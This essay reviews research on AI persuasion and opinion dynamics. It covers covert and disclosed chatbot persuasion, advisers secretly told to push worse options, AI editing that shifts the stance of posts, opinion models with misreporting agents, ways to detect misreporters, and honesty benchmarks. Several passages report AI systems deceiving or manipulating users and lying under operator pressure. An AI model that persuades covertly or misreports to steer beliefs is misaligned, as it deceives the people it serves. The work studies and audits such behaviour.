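After the first experiment, a second chatbot told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Under the simple exposure rule, in which an agent loses its influence ρ once exposed, these people would have stayed at their raised level of belief. A better rule would also move them back, perhaps slightly past their starting point. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning about the deception from that of the rebuttal. The correction was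 also immediate, which it seldom would be outside a laboratory.

### Hidden and declared aims

Most of these participants knew they were in a study and discussed a subject they hadn't chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on one economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

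Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary among people.) On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. If the open conversation had a weight of one sixth, the covert campaign's total weight was about 0.016, or 0.002 a week. At that rate, a chatbot would need almost seven years to halve a user's distance from its target, even if none of the effect faded.

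The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up the policy, while the open conversation was about the policy throughout. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. The experiment therefore does not show that hidden aims fail because they are hidden. It shows how little influence a chatbot gets when it depends on users to raise the subject, but not what happens when they ask for advice on exactly the matter the chatbot is meant to influence.

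Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. The 233 participants consulted AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the share of people who preferred that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful. People probably have weaker views on fitness trackers than on economic policy, but it may matter more that every conversation was about the decision at stake.

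Findings differ on whether it helps to tell users what a chatbot is trying to do. In *Just the Facts* (2026), chatbots argued against conspiracy beliefs under several conditions. When participants were told that the chatbot would try to persuade them, their beliefs fell by 9.1 points after the conversation, which was not detectably different from the drop with the standard version. Only forbidding the chatbot to use facts or reasoned counterarguments clearly weakened the effect.

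By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion on British policy questions. Its disclosure was more thorough, since a card shown before the chat included the chatbot's instructions word for word. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson also gives some protection. Perhaps people discount a declared persuader when the question is about values or priorities, and much less when checkable facts support the persuader's case. Until somebody tests both kinds of question with the same warning, a modeller should try a range of discounts, including none.

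### Whether the chatbot holds its position

Users seem to expect a chatbot to hold its position as firmly as the misreporting agent does. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

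In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate one of 50 controversial topics with GPT-4o, which they told to take the opposite side. Afterwards they asked the model, too, for its opinion in light of the conversation. Without personal information about the user, the model moved by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale, and the gap between user and model shrank from 3.46 to 1.71. With that information, the model moved by an average of 1.48 points.

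Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted. Users of the standard chatbot changed by 0.87 points and the control group by 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the control group had read a statement opposing their view, so the comparison shows only that debating added little to reading. It also treats changes in either direction the same. The published averages imply some movement toward the chatbot. The gap between users and the chatbot closed by 1.75 points, and the chatbot accounts for at most 1.19 of them. Users therefore moved at least 0.56 points, which is 16 percent of the original gap and in line with the weights from other experiments.

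The small benefit of conversation over reading also does not contradict the larger studies. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further on a 100-point scale than reading a message it had written. That equals 0.12 points on a five-point scale, the same as the difference in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which had too few participants to detect an effect that small.

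The chatbot's movement is the more serious challenge to the equations. If a user and a chatbot keep moving toward each other in the ratio 0.56 to 1.19, they meet about a third of the way from the user's position. A user at 0.5 who talks to a chatbot at 0 would end at 0.34, however long the conversation, whereas an agent that stayed fixed at 0 would bring the user all the way to 0.

Models newer than GPT-4o still have this weakness. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) covers a November report from UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers disputed chatbots' correct answers about the climate. All 15 models tested eventually accepted false statements under repeated pressure, though not on every question. Ordinary users may apply less pressure than these researchers did, especially if they think arguing is pointless. Unlike a human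 advocate, a chatbot that begins each conversation from the same instructions also returns to its original position each time. The sensible change to the opinion model is to let the agent's position drift within a conversation and return to the target at the start of the next.

### Changes to the models

| Assumption | Evidence from users | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Every listener gives the agent a weight of 1/N | One conversation closes roughly 13 to 40 percent of the gap, and people differ at least twofold | Use a weight per conversation, drawn separately for each listener |
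| Influence depends only on opinions | The number of factual claims predicts persuasion; a political leaning without argument has no detectable effect | Let the weight rise with the amount of argument |
| Listeners ignore views beyond a small radius | People who disagree with a chatbot move furthest; very distant messages lose force gradually | Use a constant P, or a smooth decline that depends on the issue and the speaker |
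| Opinions stay where the agent leaves them | About 40 percent of a shift remains after a month and 14 percent after five to ten | Add an anchor that moves slightly with each conversation |
| Listeners take reports at face value | People rarely notice false claims; disclosure weakens persuasion in some experiments and not in others | Test several discounts, including none |
| A listener who discovers a lie only stops listening | An immediate correction took belief below its starting level | Reverse earlier shifts as well as reducing ρ |
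| The agent reaches listeners in every step | Covert argument that waited for the subject to come up had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation | Separate how often the subject arises from the weight |
| Listeners say what they believe | People who came to believe a conspiracy theory more were not much readier to post about it | Give each listener a private and a public opinion |
| The agent's position never moves | GPT-4o moved further toward users than they moved toward it | Let the position drift during a conversation and reset afterwards |
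| The agent says whatever serves its target | GPT-5.2 promoted a conspiracy theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it had instructions to | Add a probability that the chatbot refuses or argues the other side |

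## From individual users to a whole population

The central model's weight of 1/N does not suit a chatbot, which talks to each user separately and reaches non-users only through its users.

To redraw the model for this case, take listeners with anchors and divide what each person hears between their contacts and the chatbot:

x_i(t+1) = g_i x_i(0) + (1 − g_i)[(1 − p_i) × (average opinion of i's contacts) + p_i y_i]

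As before, g_i is the weight person i keeps on their anchor, and y_i is what the chatbot tells them. The new term p_i is the chatbot's share of everything i hears, which is 0 for people who don't use it. The size of the population no longer appears.

Suppose everybody has an anchor at 0.5 with g = 0.2, half the population uses the chatbot with p = 0.1, and users and non-users mix evenly. An honest chatbot with a target of 0 brings users to 0.40 in the long run and non-users to 0.43. One that reports -1 brings them to 0.20 and 0.30. In both cases, non-users shift about two-thirds as far as users. A survey comparing the two groups would therefore understate the chatbot's effect on users. When the chatbot reports -1, the survey would show a difference of 0.10, although users have moved by 0.30.

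The population's average opinion depends only on p multiplied by the share of people who use the chatbot. For example, a chatbot that supplies a tenth of what half the population hears (p = 0.1) moves the average as far as one that supplies half of what a tenth of the population hears (p = 0.5).

The equation treats the chatbot as an extra member of the population with a position of its own, though GPT-4o made concessions to users in the debates that Jiang and colleagues ran. AI can also influence a population without talking to anybody, by altering what people say to each other.

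### AI that edits people's posts

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered an AI tool to improve users' posts, and on X, the chatbot Grok explains posts to readers. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examine how such tools affect the opinions people communicate through them.

Nine language models received human-written arguments and Twitter posts on 13 contested topics. They were told to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias is the score after editing minus the score before.

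Most models shifted text on most topics in a consistent direction. Gemma 3 12B moved Twitter posts toward "in favour" on abortion, feminism, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and toward "against" on atheism. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B turned a feminist's wry remark into a proud declaration, which raised the score from 0.70 to 0.97.

The main results leave out the many edits that reversed the writer's stance, on the assumption that nobody would publish them. Gemma 3 12B turned 61 percent of the posts against feminism into posts in favour of it, but reversed only 0.4 percent of those in favour. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model, the figures were 19 and 0.9 percent. Some reversals happened because the model missed sarcasm. For example, Ministral 3 8B turned a post mocking alarm about melting ice into a call for climate action.

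The classifiers are a weak point. They were right about 82 percent of the time on feminism, and a classifier that mistook polished, upbeat language for support would produce a similar bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their method by telling Gemma 3 12B to hold conservative or liberal views, and the bias moved as expected. This shows that the scores respond to real changes in stance, but not that an unchanged score means an unchanged opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues propose using human raters, which could settle the question.

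This kind of bias need not be strategic. The models had no target and no information about the readers. Their edits only partly matched the opinions they gave when asked directly (a correlation of 0.41), and on atheism the two went in opposite directions. Unlike a misreporting agent, which chooses each report according to the listener's opinion, an editing model changes a post in the same way whoever reads it. However, the test with political views suggests that an operator could set the direction of the bias by adding one sentence.

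### How a small bias grows

Tsirtsis and colleagues add the editing to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. People still average their anchor with what their contacts say, but they see each contact's opinion x only after the AI has transformed it. In the simplest version the transformation is

f(x) = (1 − p)x + pc

Here c is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and p is how strongly it pulls other opinions toward c. Substituting this into the Friedkin-Johnsen rule gives the chatbot equation above, with c in place of the report y_i. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes.

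Opinions provably always settle into a single equilibrium. If everyone has the same anchor weight g and the same total influence on others, the population's average equilibrium opinion, X, is easy to find. The average of the initial opinions is written X₀.

1. At equilibrium, the average reproduces itself: X = gX₀ + (1 − g)[(1 − p)X + pc].
2. Solving for the shift gives X − X₀ = (c − X₀) × (1 − g)p / [g + (1 − g)p].
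3. A single round of editing, with no social influence, would shift the average by p(c − X₀).
4. Dividing the long-run shift by the single edit gives the amplification, (1 − g) / [g + (1 − g)p].

Take an anchor weight of 0.2, a starting average of 0.5, c = 0.8 and an AI pull of 0.1. One edit moves the average opinion by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. People then move toward the edited posts, write new posts from their new positions, and the AI edits those too. The average goes from 0.5 to 0.524 after one round and 0.541 after two, and it settles at about 0.586. The total shift is 0.086, or 2.9 times the effect of one edit. (On the cooperative's scale from -1 to 1, the shift would be 0.17.)

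The table keeps everything the same except the anchor weight.

| Anchor weight g | Amplification | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

Amplification brings the whole population to c only if nobody has an anchor. In the worked case, the average covers only 29 percent of the distance to c, and people with different anchors still disagree. Even if the AI rewrote every post to express exactly 0.8 (p = 1), the average would reach only 0.74, because a fifth of each person's opinion would still come from their anchor.

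An operator who wanted an average of 0.8 would therefore have to overshoot, much as the misreporting agent does. A pull of 0.375 would be enough with c set to 1, but no pull would be enough with c set to 0.8.

For unequal populations, Tsirtsis and colleagues derive a formula in which each person's shift depends on the gap between c and what that person would hear from their contacts if there were no AI. They state that the sign of this gap determines which way the person moves. That is certain only when the gap has the same sign for everybody, because each person's shift also depends on the shifts of their contacts. Somebody whose contacts would be slightly above c without the AI can still move up if the AI has pulled those contacts up by a larger amount.

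### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the model without the simplifying assumptions by running it on samples of real networks from Twitter (81,306 users), Facebook and Google Plus. They replaced the straight-line transformation with curves estimated from Gemma 3 12B's actual edits, and applied the edits only to posts by some users, the "AI adopters". The users' opinions were simulated and started around 0.25 or 0.75.

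As more users adopted AI, the average opinion on abortion moved further towards the AI's bias. When 60 percent of users had adopted it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, though that maximum isn't typical. The shift grew as anchors weakened, and it was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI was biased towards the smaller side. In the straight-line model, amplification can't exceed (1 − g)/g, where g is the anchor weight, so a factor of 8.9 would require g to be about 0.1 or less.

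The guarantee of a single equilibrium no longer holds with the estimated curves. Some individual opinions on the Twitter and Google Plus networks never stopped changing, although the average settled.

An extended version lets people become less stubborn as their contacts' opinions diverge from theirs, and lets people with strong opinions use AI less. In this version, the average opinion moved furthest toward the AI's bias when stubbornness hardly weakened and people with strong opinions cut back most on AI. Both results contradict the main model, in which greater stubbornness and less AI editing reduce the shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it is worth checking before building on this version.

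### The audit of Grok's explanations

A platform can also influence how readers interpret a post it hasn't edited. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the "Explain this post" feature on X with 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. They ran each post five times through a Grok 4.1 model, using the instructions X has published for the feature. Each run produced three claims, 1,170 in all, and GPT-5.4 classified their stance.

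Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims were supportive and 4 percent were opposed. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38.

X's instructions contain four guidelines on content, and Tsirtsis and colleagues removed them one at a time. Only one accounted for the bias, the guideline that Grok should give "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without it, neither the extra support for pro-life posts nor the extra opposition to pro-choice ones was statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias was intended.

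The audit covers one topic, uses posts from 2016, and measures what Grok writes rather than what readers come to believe. Its result supports treating c as a design choice in the opinion model, because the editing models leaned in favour of abortion while Grok's explanations leaned against it.

### A simulated population of chatbot users

In the editing model, AI has the same pull on everyone. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) varied how a chatbot treats its users and whom those users talk to. They simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Language models played both the people and the chatbot, and each person had a profile with traits such as age, religion and politics.

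In each of seven rounds, a simulated person exchanged views with one contact and, in most versions, with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to agree, disagree or stay neutral. It received either the user's last answer, the user's profile, or no information about the user. The outcome was the difference between the final average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rating in groups without a chatbot.

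In mixed groups, a neutral chatbot that knew nothing about the user shifted ratings by 0.069. A chatbot that disagreed with the user shifted them by 0.123, and by 0.211 if it also knew the user's profile. Knowing only the user's last answer did not help (0.098). Chatbots that agreed with users had less effect than those that disagreed, perhaps because people who already hold an extreme view cannot become more extreme on a five-point scale.

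Group make-up mattered most for the neutral chatbot. Its effect rose from 0.069 to 0.123 in groups of similar people, while the effect of the disagreeing chatbot without a profile hardly changed (0.128). Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push one another toward extremes and that a neutral chatbot interrupts this. Their measure records the size of a shift but not its direction, so it can't confirm that the groups became more moderate. Some of the 0.069 may also be noise, because two runs of the same discussion rarely end with identical averages, even when the chatbot has no effect.

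Profiles also have a larger effect than experiments on real people would suggest. The increase from 0.123 to 0.211 equals about two points on a 100-point scale, while personalisation added less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Simulated people may be unusually easy to persuade with arguments that refer to their profiles, because they consist largely of those profiles. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on people, and their method can't support stronger claims.

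### Language models as simulated people

Simulated populations let researchers study a misreporting agent without lying to thousands of real people for a year, which would be unethical. The value of these simulations depends on whether language-model agents change their opinions as people do.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, made the most direct comparison. They recruited 2,832 US residents to discuss 107 topics in groups of four, and kept the 697 groups (2,788 people) in which everyone finished and gave valid answers. Each participant gave a private opinion, wrote public posts, chatted with the three others in turn and gave a private opinion again. The researchers then built a digital twin of each person from their demographic details, initial opinion and first post, and had the twins hold the discussions.

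The twins' opinions converged much more strongly than the people's did. Training three small models on the human conversations brought convergence closer to the human level, even for new groups and new topics, but the models still differed from people in how individuals changed their opinions. A population of twins without this training would make any persuader look better at producing consensus than it is.

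Weak anchors are one likely reason. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds and fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the results. The average anchor weight was 0.18 for GPT-4o mini and only 0.02 for Mistral Large, with three other models in between. In the worked case of AI editing, a population like the GPT-4o mini agents would settle at about 0.60 and one like the Mistral Large agents at about 0.75, so the choice of model would matter more than most of the assumptions under study. The low weights are partly due to the set-up, because nobody has strong feelings about Noah and the prompt told agents to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions.

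Agents also drift toward the opinions their model learned in training. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, gave pairs of agents opposing or similar views on 12 topics and separated four influences on their opinions:

- the other agent's arguments
- the model's own view of the topic
- a tendency to agree with any statement
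- the opinion stated first

The model's own view explained the most for all six models tested. Most of the opinion change happened in the first one or two rounds. The other agent's arguments mattered relatively more for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1, the most capable of the six, but these two also changed their opinions least overall.

This drift can be mistaken for persuasion. If the misreporting agent's target is near the model's default position, listeners will move toward it whatever the agent reports. A modeller can check for this by running the same population without a persuader, and again with the statement negated. Brockers and colleagues showed that training Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change moved the point toward which its agents drifted. Training can therefore reduce the problem if the modeller has suitable data for the population.

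Whether opinions change at all can depend on which model is used. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placed 100 agents on networks and had them debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. At the start, half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. Llama 3.2 3B agents moved toward agreement in all networks where the two sides had contact, while Gemma 3 4B agents stayed evenly split. When only ten agents agreed at the start and they had contact only with opponents, most of the Llama population still moved to the agreeing side, while the Gemma population hardly changed. The Gemma agents did move when they were told what their neighbours thought. Both models are small, and larger ones may differ less, but a result from a single model is still hard to interpret.

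A simulation can produce plausible final opinions even when it misrepresents how people reach them. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics* (2025), agents calibrated on real data produced population-level changes comparable to those of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but their opinions shifted abruptly rather than gradually as in that model. A strategy of leading listeners in small steps would be difficult to test on such agents.

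### Persuaders among agents

Agent populations are also worth studying in their own right because AI agents increasingly work in groups and influence one another. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations with four GPT and Gemini models. In each simulation, one or two persuaders with fixed positions tried to persuade the other agents in a network of 18 to 42 agents. After each round, a separate question measured every agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

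With one persuader, 69 to 83 percent of agents in the sparser networks moved at least 0.1 toward it over ten rounds, compared with 22 to 52 percent in the densest network. But the number of its messages an agent saw barely predicted how far that agent moved, so it is unclear how much of the change the persuader caused. With two opposing persuaders, average opinions ended close to the model's own view, and the number of messages an agent saw did predict its movement. Over a whole run, direct messages accounted for shifts of 0.16 to 0.26 toward one persuader and 0.22 to 0.32 toward the other, while messages passed on by other agents accounted for at most about 0.05.

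The agents rarely announced changing their minds. Only 0.18 percent of their messages openly reversed a position and 12 percent softened one, so someone reading the conversation would miss much of the change in opinion. These results have no human baseline. The simulations also gave agents starting opinions based on their distance from the persuaders in the network, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the network from that of the initial opinions.

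Agents that follow the majority can behave quite differently from listeners who average. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) models agents that choose between two opinions, A and B, alongside a stubborn minority that always supports A:

m = tanh[β(m_tot + h)]

Here m is the share of ordinary agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, and m_tot is the same difference with the stubborn agents included. β measures how closely agents follow the majority, and h is any lean they have toward A. If the ordinary agents start out mostly supporting B, a small stubborn minority changes little. Above a critical ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents, the majority for B collapses and the whole group switches to A.

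With β = 2 and no lean, the equation gives a tipping point of about 19 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones. A slight lean toward A (h = 0.1) lowers it to about 11. Under DeGroot averaging, a single stubborn agent eventually wins over a group of any size. A persuader in the two-opinion model gains nothing by overstating its position, since there is no opinion beyond A to report. It could gain by posing as several agents, because its influence depends on how many stubborn voices the others hear.

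## Detecting misreporting and making it costly

The modeller adds a penalty to the equations to restrain the misreporting agent. In practice, somebody has to notice a misreport and react to it, or a developer has to train the agent to avoid misreporting. The operator of a social network is well placed to notice misreports because it sees what everybody posts.

### A network where anyone may misreport

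Jalan and Papachristou (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, work out what such a platform could discover. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model and let any set of people misreport their anchors. Each misreporter picks one false anchor before the discussion starts, then behaves exactly as an honest person with that anchor would. A misreporter states the same opinion to everyone, and that opinion shifts under the influence of others.

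Person i has a true anchor s_i, gives it the weight α_i, and ends up expressing the opinion z_i. Their cost is

c_i = (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij (z_i − z_j)² + α_i (z_i − s_i)²

The first part measures disagreement with the people i has ties to, where w_ij is the strength of the tie. The second part measures how far i's expressed opinion is from what i really thinks. Lying has no penalty of its own, and a false anchor can be as extreme as the misreporter likes. (Jalan and Papachristou call α_i "susceptibility to persuasion", but a person with a higher α_i is harder to persuade.)

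If everybody keeps adjusting their expressed opinion to lower this cost, opinions settle at

z = Bs, with B = ((I − A)L + A)⁻¹A

A is the diagonal matrix of the weights α_i, and I is the identity matrix. L is the network's Laplacian, which has each person's total tie strength on the diagonal and −w_ij everywhere else. (The published update rule divides by 1 + Σw_ij. Anyone who codes it should divide by α_i + (1 − α_i)Σw_ij instead, which is what the cost and the formula for B imply.)

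A misreporter replaces s_i with a stated anchor s'_i, which changes the final opinions to z' = Bs'. The entry B_ji says how far j's final opinion moves when i's stated anchor moves by one unit. Setting the derivative of i's cost to zero gives one equation per misreporter:

(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij (B_ii − B_ji)(z'_i − z'_j) + α_i B_ii (z'_i − s_i) = 0

For honest people, s'_j = s_j. Since z' depends linearly on the stated anchors, ten misreporters give ten linear equations in ten unknowns, whose solution is the equilibrium.

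Suppose two people, A and B, hold opinions of 0.6 and -0.6, with a tie of strength 1 and α = 0.5. If both are honest, they settle at 0.2 and -0.2. If both may misreport, the equations reduce to 5s'_A + s'_B = 6s_A and s'_A + 5s'_B = 6s_B.

| Who misreports | Stated anchors | Final opinions | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6 and -0.6 | 0.2 and -0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Only A | 0.84 and -0.6 | 0.36 and -0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
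| Both | 0.9 and -0.9 | 0.3 and -0.3 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

A gains if only A misreports. If B misreports too, both are worse off than if both had been honest, but neither can do better by becoming honest while the other still misreports, because its own cost would rise to 0.25.

Jalan and Papachristou define the Price of Misreporting as everybody's total cost with misreporting divided by the total without it. Here it is 1.17 if only A misreports and 1.41 if both do. For the case in which everybody misreports and has the same α, they publish an upper bound:

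Price ≤ (λ + 4a)(λ + a)² / a⁵, with a = α/(1 − α)

λ is the largest eigenvalue of L, which is never more than twice the highest total tie strength of any one person. For A and B it is 2. The table shows what happens when both misreport.

| α | A's stated anchor | Final gap if honest | Final gap if both misreport | Price | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.07 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 5.0 | about 640,000 |
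| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The last row contradicts the bound, since 1.02 is more than 0.08. The error probably comes from the proof, which uses a simpler formula for the final opinions. At α = 0.5, that formula puts A and B at 0.4 and -0.4, whereas the equilibrium equations give 0.3 and -0.3. The error doesn't affect the equilibrium equations, but the bound is unreliable until it is repaired.

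The price is highest where people give the most weight to each other's opinions. But in the first row, A states an anchor of 4.07 on a scale that ends at 1, so the price there is high partly because people are allowed to state opinions outside the scale.

### Misreporting on three real networks

Jalan and Papachristou simulated misreporting on networks of 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election, 556 Reddit users who posted about politics, and 1,490 political blogs. They estimated the Twitter and Reddit users' anchors from the tone of their posts, and set the anchors of liberal blogs to -1 and conservative blogs to 1.

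In most runs, the better-connected half of each network misreported. On Reddit, the opinions people would have expressed honestly explained 94 percent of the variation in misreporters' final opinions at α = 0.5 and 78 percent at α = 0.25. On Twitter, those honest opinions explained less than 25 percent at either value. For the blogs, they explained 74 percent at α = 0.5 and 18 percent at α = 0.25. An observer who knows only how many people misreport therefore can't tell how badly they have distorted the discussion.

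Well-connected blogs shifted more than others, and liberal blogs changed sides more often than conservative ones. Jalan and Papachristou found no link between how well connected Twitter or Reddit users were and how much they shifted, so a platform can't assume that its best-connected users are the ones to monitor.

They also varied the share of misreporters from 1 to 10 percent of each network, starting with the best-connected people. Even 1 percent, or six people in the Twitter or Reddit network, could change the outcome by orders of magnitude. This result is close to a worst case, because the misreporters were the most influential people and could state anchors far outside any normal range.

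Adding misreporters sometimes reduced disagreement, because people with opposing aims offset one another. The example with A and B shows part of this effect. When B starts to misreport too, the average opinion returns from 0.12 to 0, although the gap between A and B grows. A platform that removes a misreporter can therefore increase disagreement.

### Two ways to find misreporters

The first method runs the model backwards. A platform that knows the network and every α_i can calculate the stated anchors from the final opinions:

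s' = A⁻¹((I − A)L + A)z'

For A and B, who end at 0.3 and -0.3, this gives 2 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 for A and -0.9 for B. But the platform can't tell from this calculation whether A really believes 0.9. For that, it needs a baseline, such as the average opinion in earlier data. It uses a t-test to check whether the average stated anchor differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain.

The test made no errors at the 5 percent level with randomly chosen misreporters on Twitter and Reddit. However, Jalan and Papachristou set the baseline to the exact average of the true anchors, so without misreporting the difference was exactly zero and a false alarm was impossible. A real platform would have an older and rougher baseline, and might mistake an honest change of mind for manipulation.

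The test also measures only the average, so it would miss A and B's false anchors, which average 0 just as their true ones do. A campaign that pushes both sides outward by the same amount could polarise a network without the test detecting it.

The second method tries to identify individuals:

1. Calculate the stated anchors as before.
2. Find a formula that predicts people's anchors from known features, such as the community they belong to. Repeatedly set aside the people whom the formula fits worst, so that misreporters don't distort it.
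3. Measure the gap between each person's stated anchor and the prediction.
4. Pick out the people with the largest gaps.

The platform must know the number of misreporters to decide how many people to pick. It also needs features that determine honest opinions. Someone whose sincere views are unusual for their community would look like a misreporter.

Jalan and Papachristou report high accuracy when 5 to 20 percent of people, chosen at random, misreported. For the blogs, membership in the liberal or conservative community determined the true anchor exactly, which is rare in real communities.

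Their mathematical guarantee covers fewer cases. For a network with two communities, they state that the method finds every misreporter if there are fewer than n₁/17 of them, where n₁ is the size of the larger community. They conclude that it can find up to nine misreporting blogs, but the formula gives at least 43, because the larger community must contain at least 745 of the 1,490 blogs. A limit based on the larger community also can't be right in general. With communities of 1,700 and 10 people, it would allow 99 misreporters, but ten could fill the small community and leave no honest member to learn from.

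For K communities of nearly equal size, the published limit on misreporters is 1/(16K + 1) of the population, or about 3 percent for two communities and 0.6 percent for ten. Jalan and Papachristou note that recovery can fail if the misreporters include everyone in the smallest community. They tested recovery with randomly chosen misreporters, but an organised campaign could concentrate on one community.

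AI accounts can shift opinion and leave before a platform investigates. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated 200 human-like agents and 80 AI agents that argued against the majority view on abortion. When the AI agents left after 30 of the 50 rounds, opposition at the end was still 5.5 percentage points higher than without them. A platform that investigated then would find no AI accounts to remove. The paper also points out that a few very active accounts can have the same effect as many moderately active ones, so a platform can't tell from the outcome who caused it.

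Neither of Jalan and Papachristou's methods would catch a chatbot that misreports in private. The platform sees users' posts but not the chatbot conversations that influenced them, so at best it would flag the users.

### What could replace each penalty for a chatbot

An auditor has to test a chatbot directly. Each of the five penalties has a possible counterpart for chatbots, but some of these counterparts can currently be measured better than others.

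| Penalty on | Possible measure | Measurable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the true opinion | Compare statements made under pressure with answers to neutral questions | For facts, mostly as a lie or no lie; not for opinions |
| Differences between reports | Put one question to the chatbot through many simulated users | Yes, by anybody who can use the chatbot |
| Speed of change | Put the same questions to successive versions | Yes, if somebody keeps the old versions or their answers |
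| Change unlike a listener's | Measure how far the chatbot gives way in an argument | Yes, but a penalty on firmness would reward giving in |
| Sum of absolute misreports | Estimate how many real conversations contain a misstatement | Partly, by a developer with access to the conversations |

### Comparing statements with beliefs

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. Many tests of AI honesty instead measure how much a model knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020.

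1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, for example while it writes a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, it answers three neutral questions about the same fact. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that its answers are consistent.
3. A second language model works out which version of the fact each answer supports.
4. If the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent belief, it counts as a lie. An evasive answer doesn't, and neither does an answer from a model with no consistent belief.

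*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure in the test. In one, the model has to defend a falsehood it told earlier. In another, the operator's instructions contain the facts but encourage the model to tell the user something else. This second kind is the closest to a misreporting chatbot, and it can be tested without asking the model what it believes because the facts are in the instructions.

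In 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate but tended to be less honest. The automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86 percent of the cases checked, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Honesty scores from different publications may not be comparable. Ren and colleagues average over all examples, while *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes only those it treats as well defined. Suppose a model answers honestly in 40 percent of examples, evades in 30 percent and lies in 30 percent. Its honesty score is 70 percent if evasive answers count as "not lying", and 57 percent if they are left out.

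Newer models do better, though the improvement has not been steady. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about new models), Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 90.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89.1 percent. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When the operator's instructions called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning described these claims as false but low in harm.

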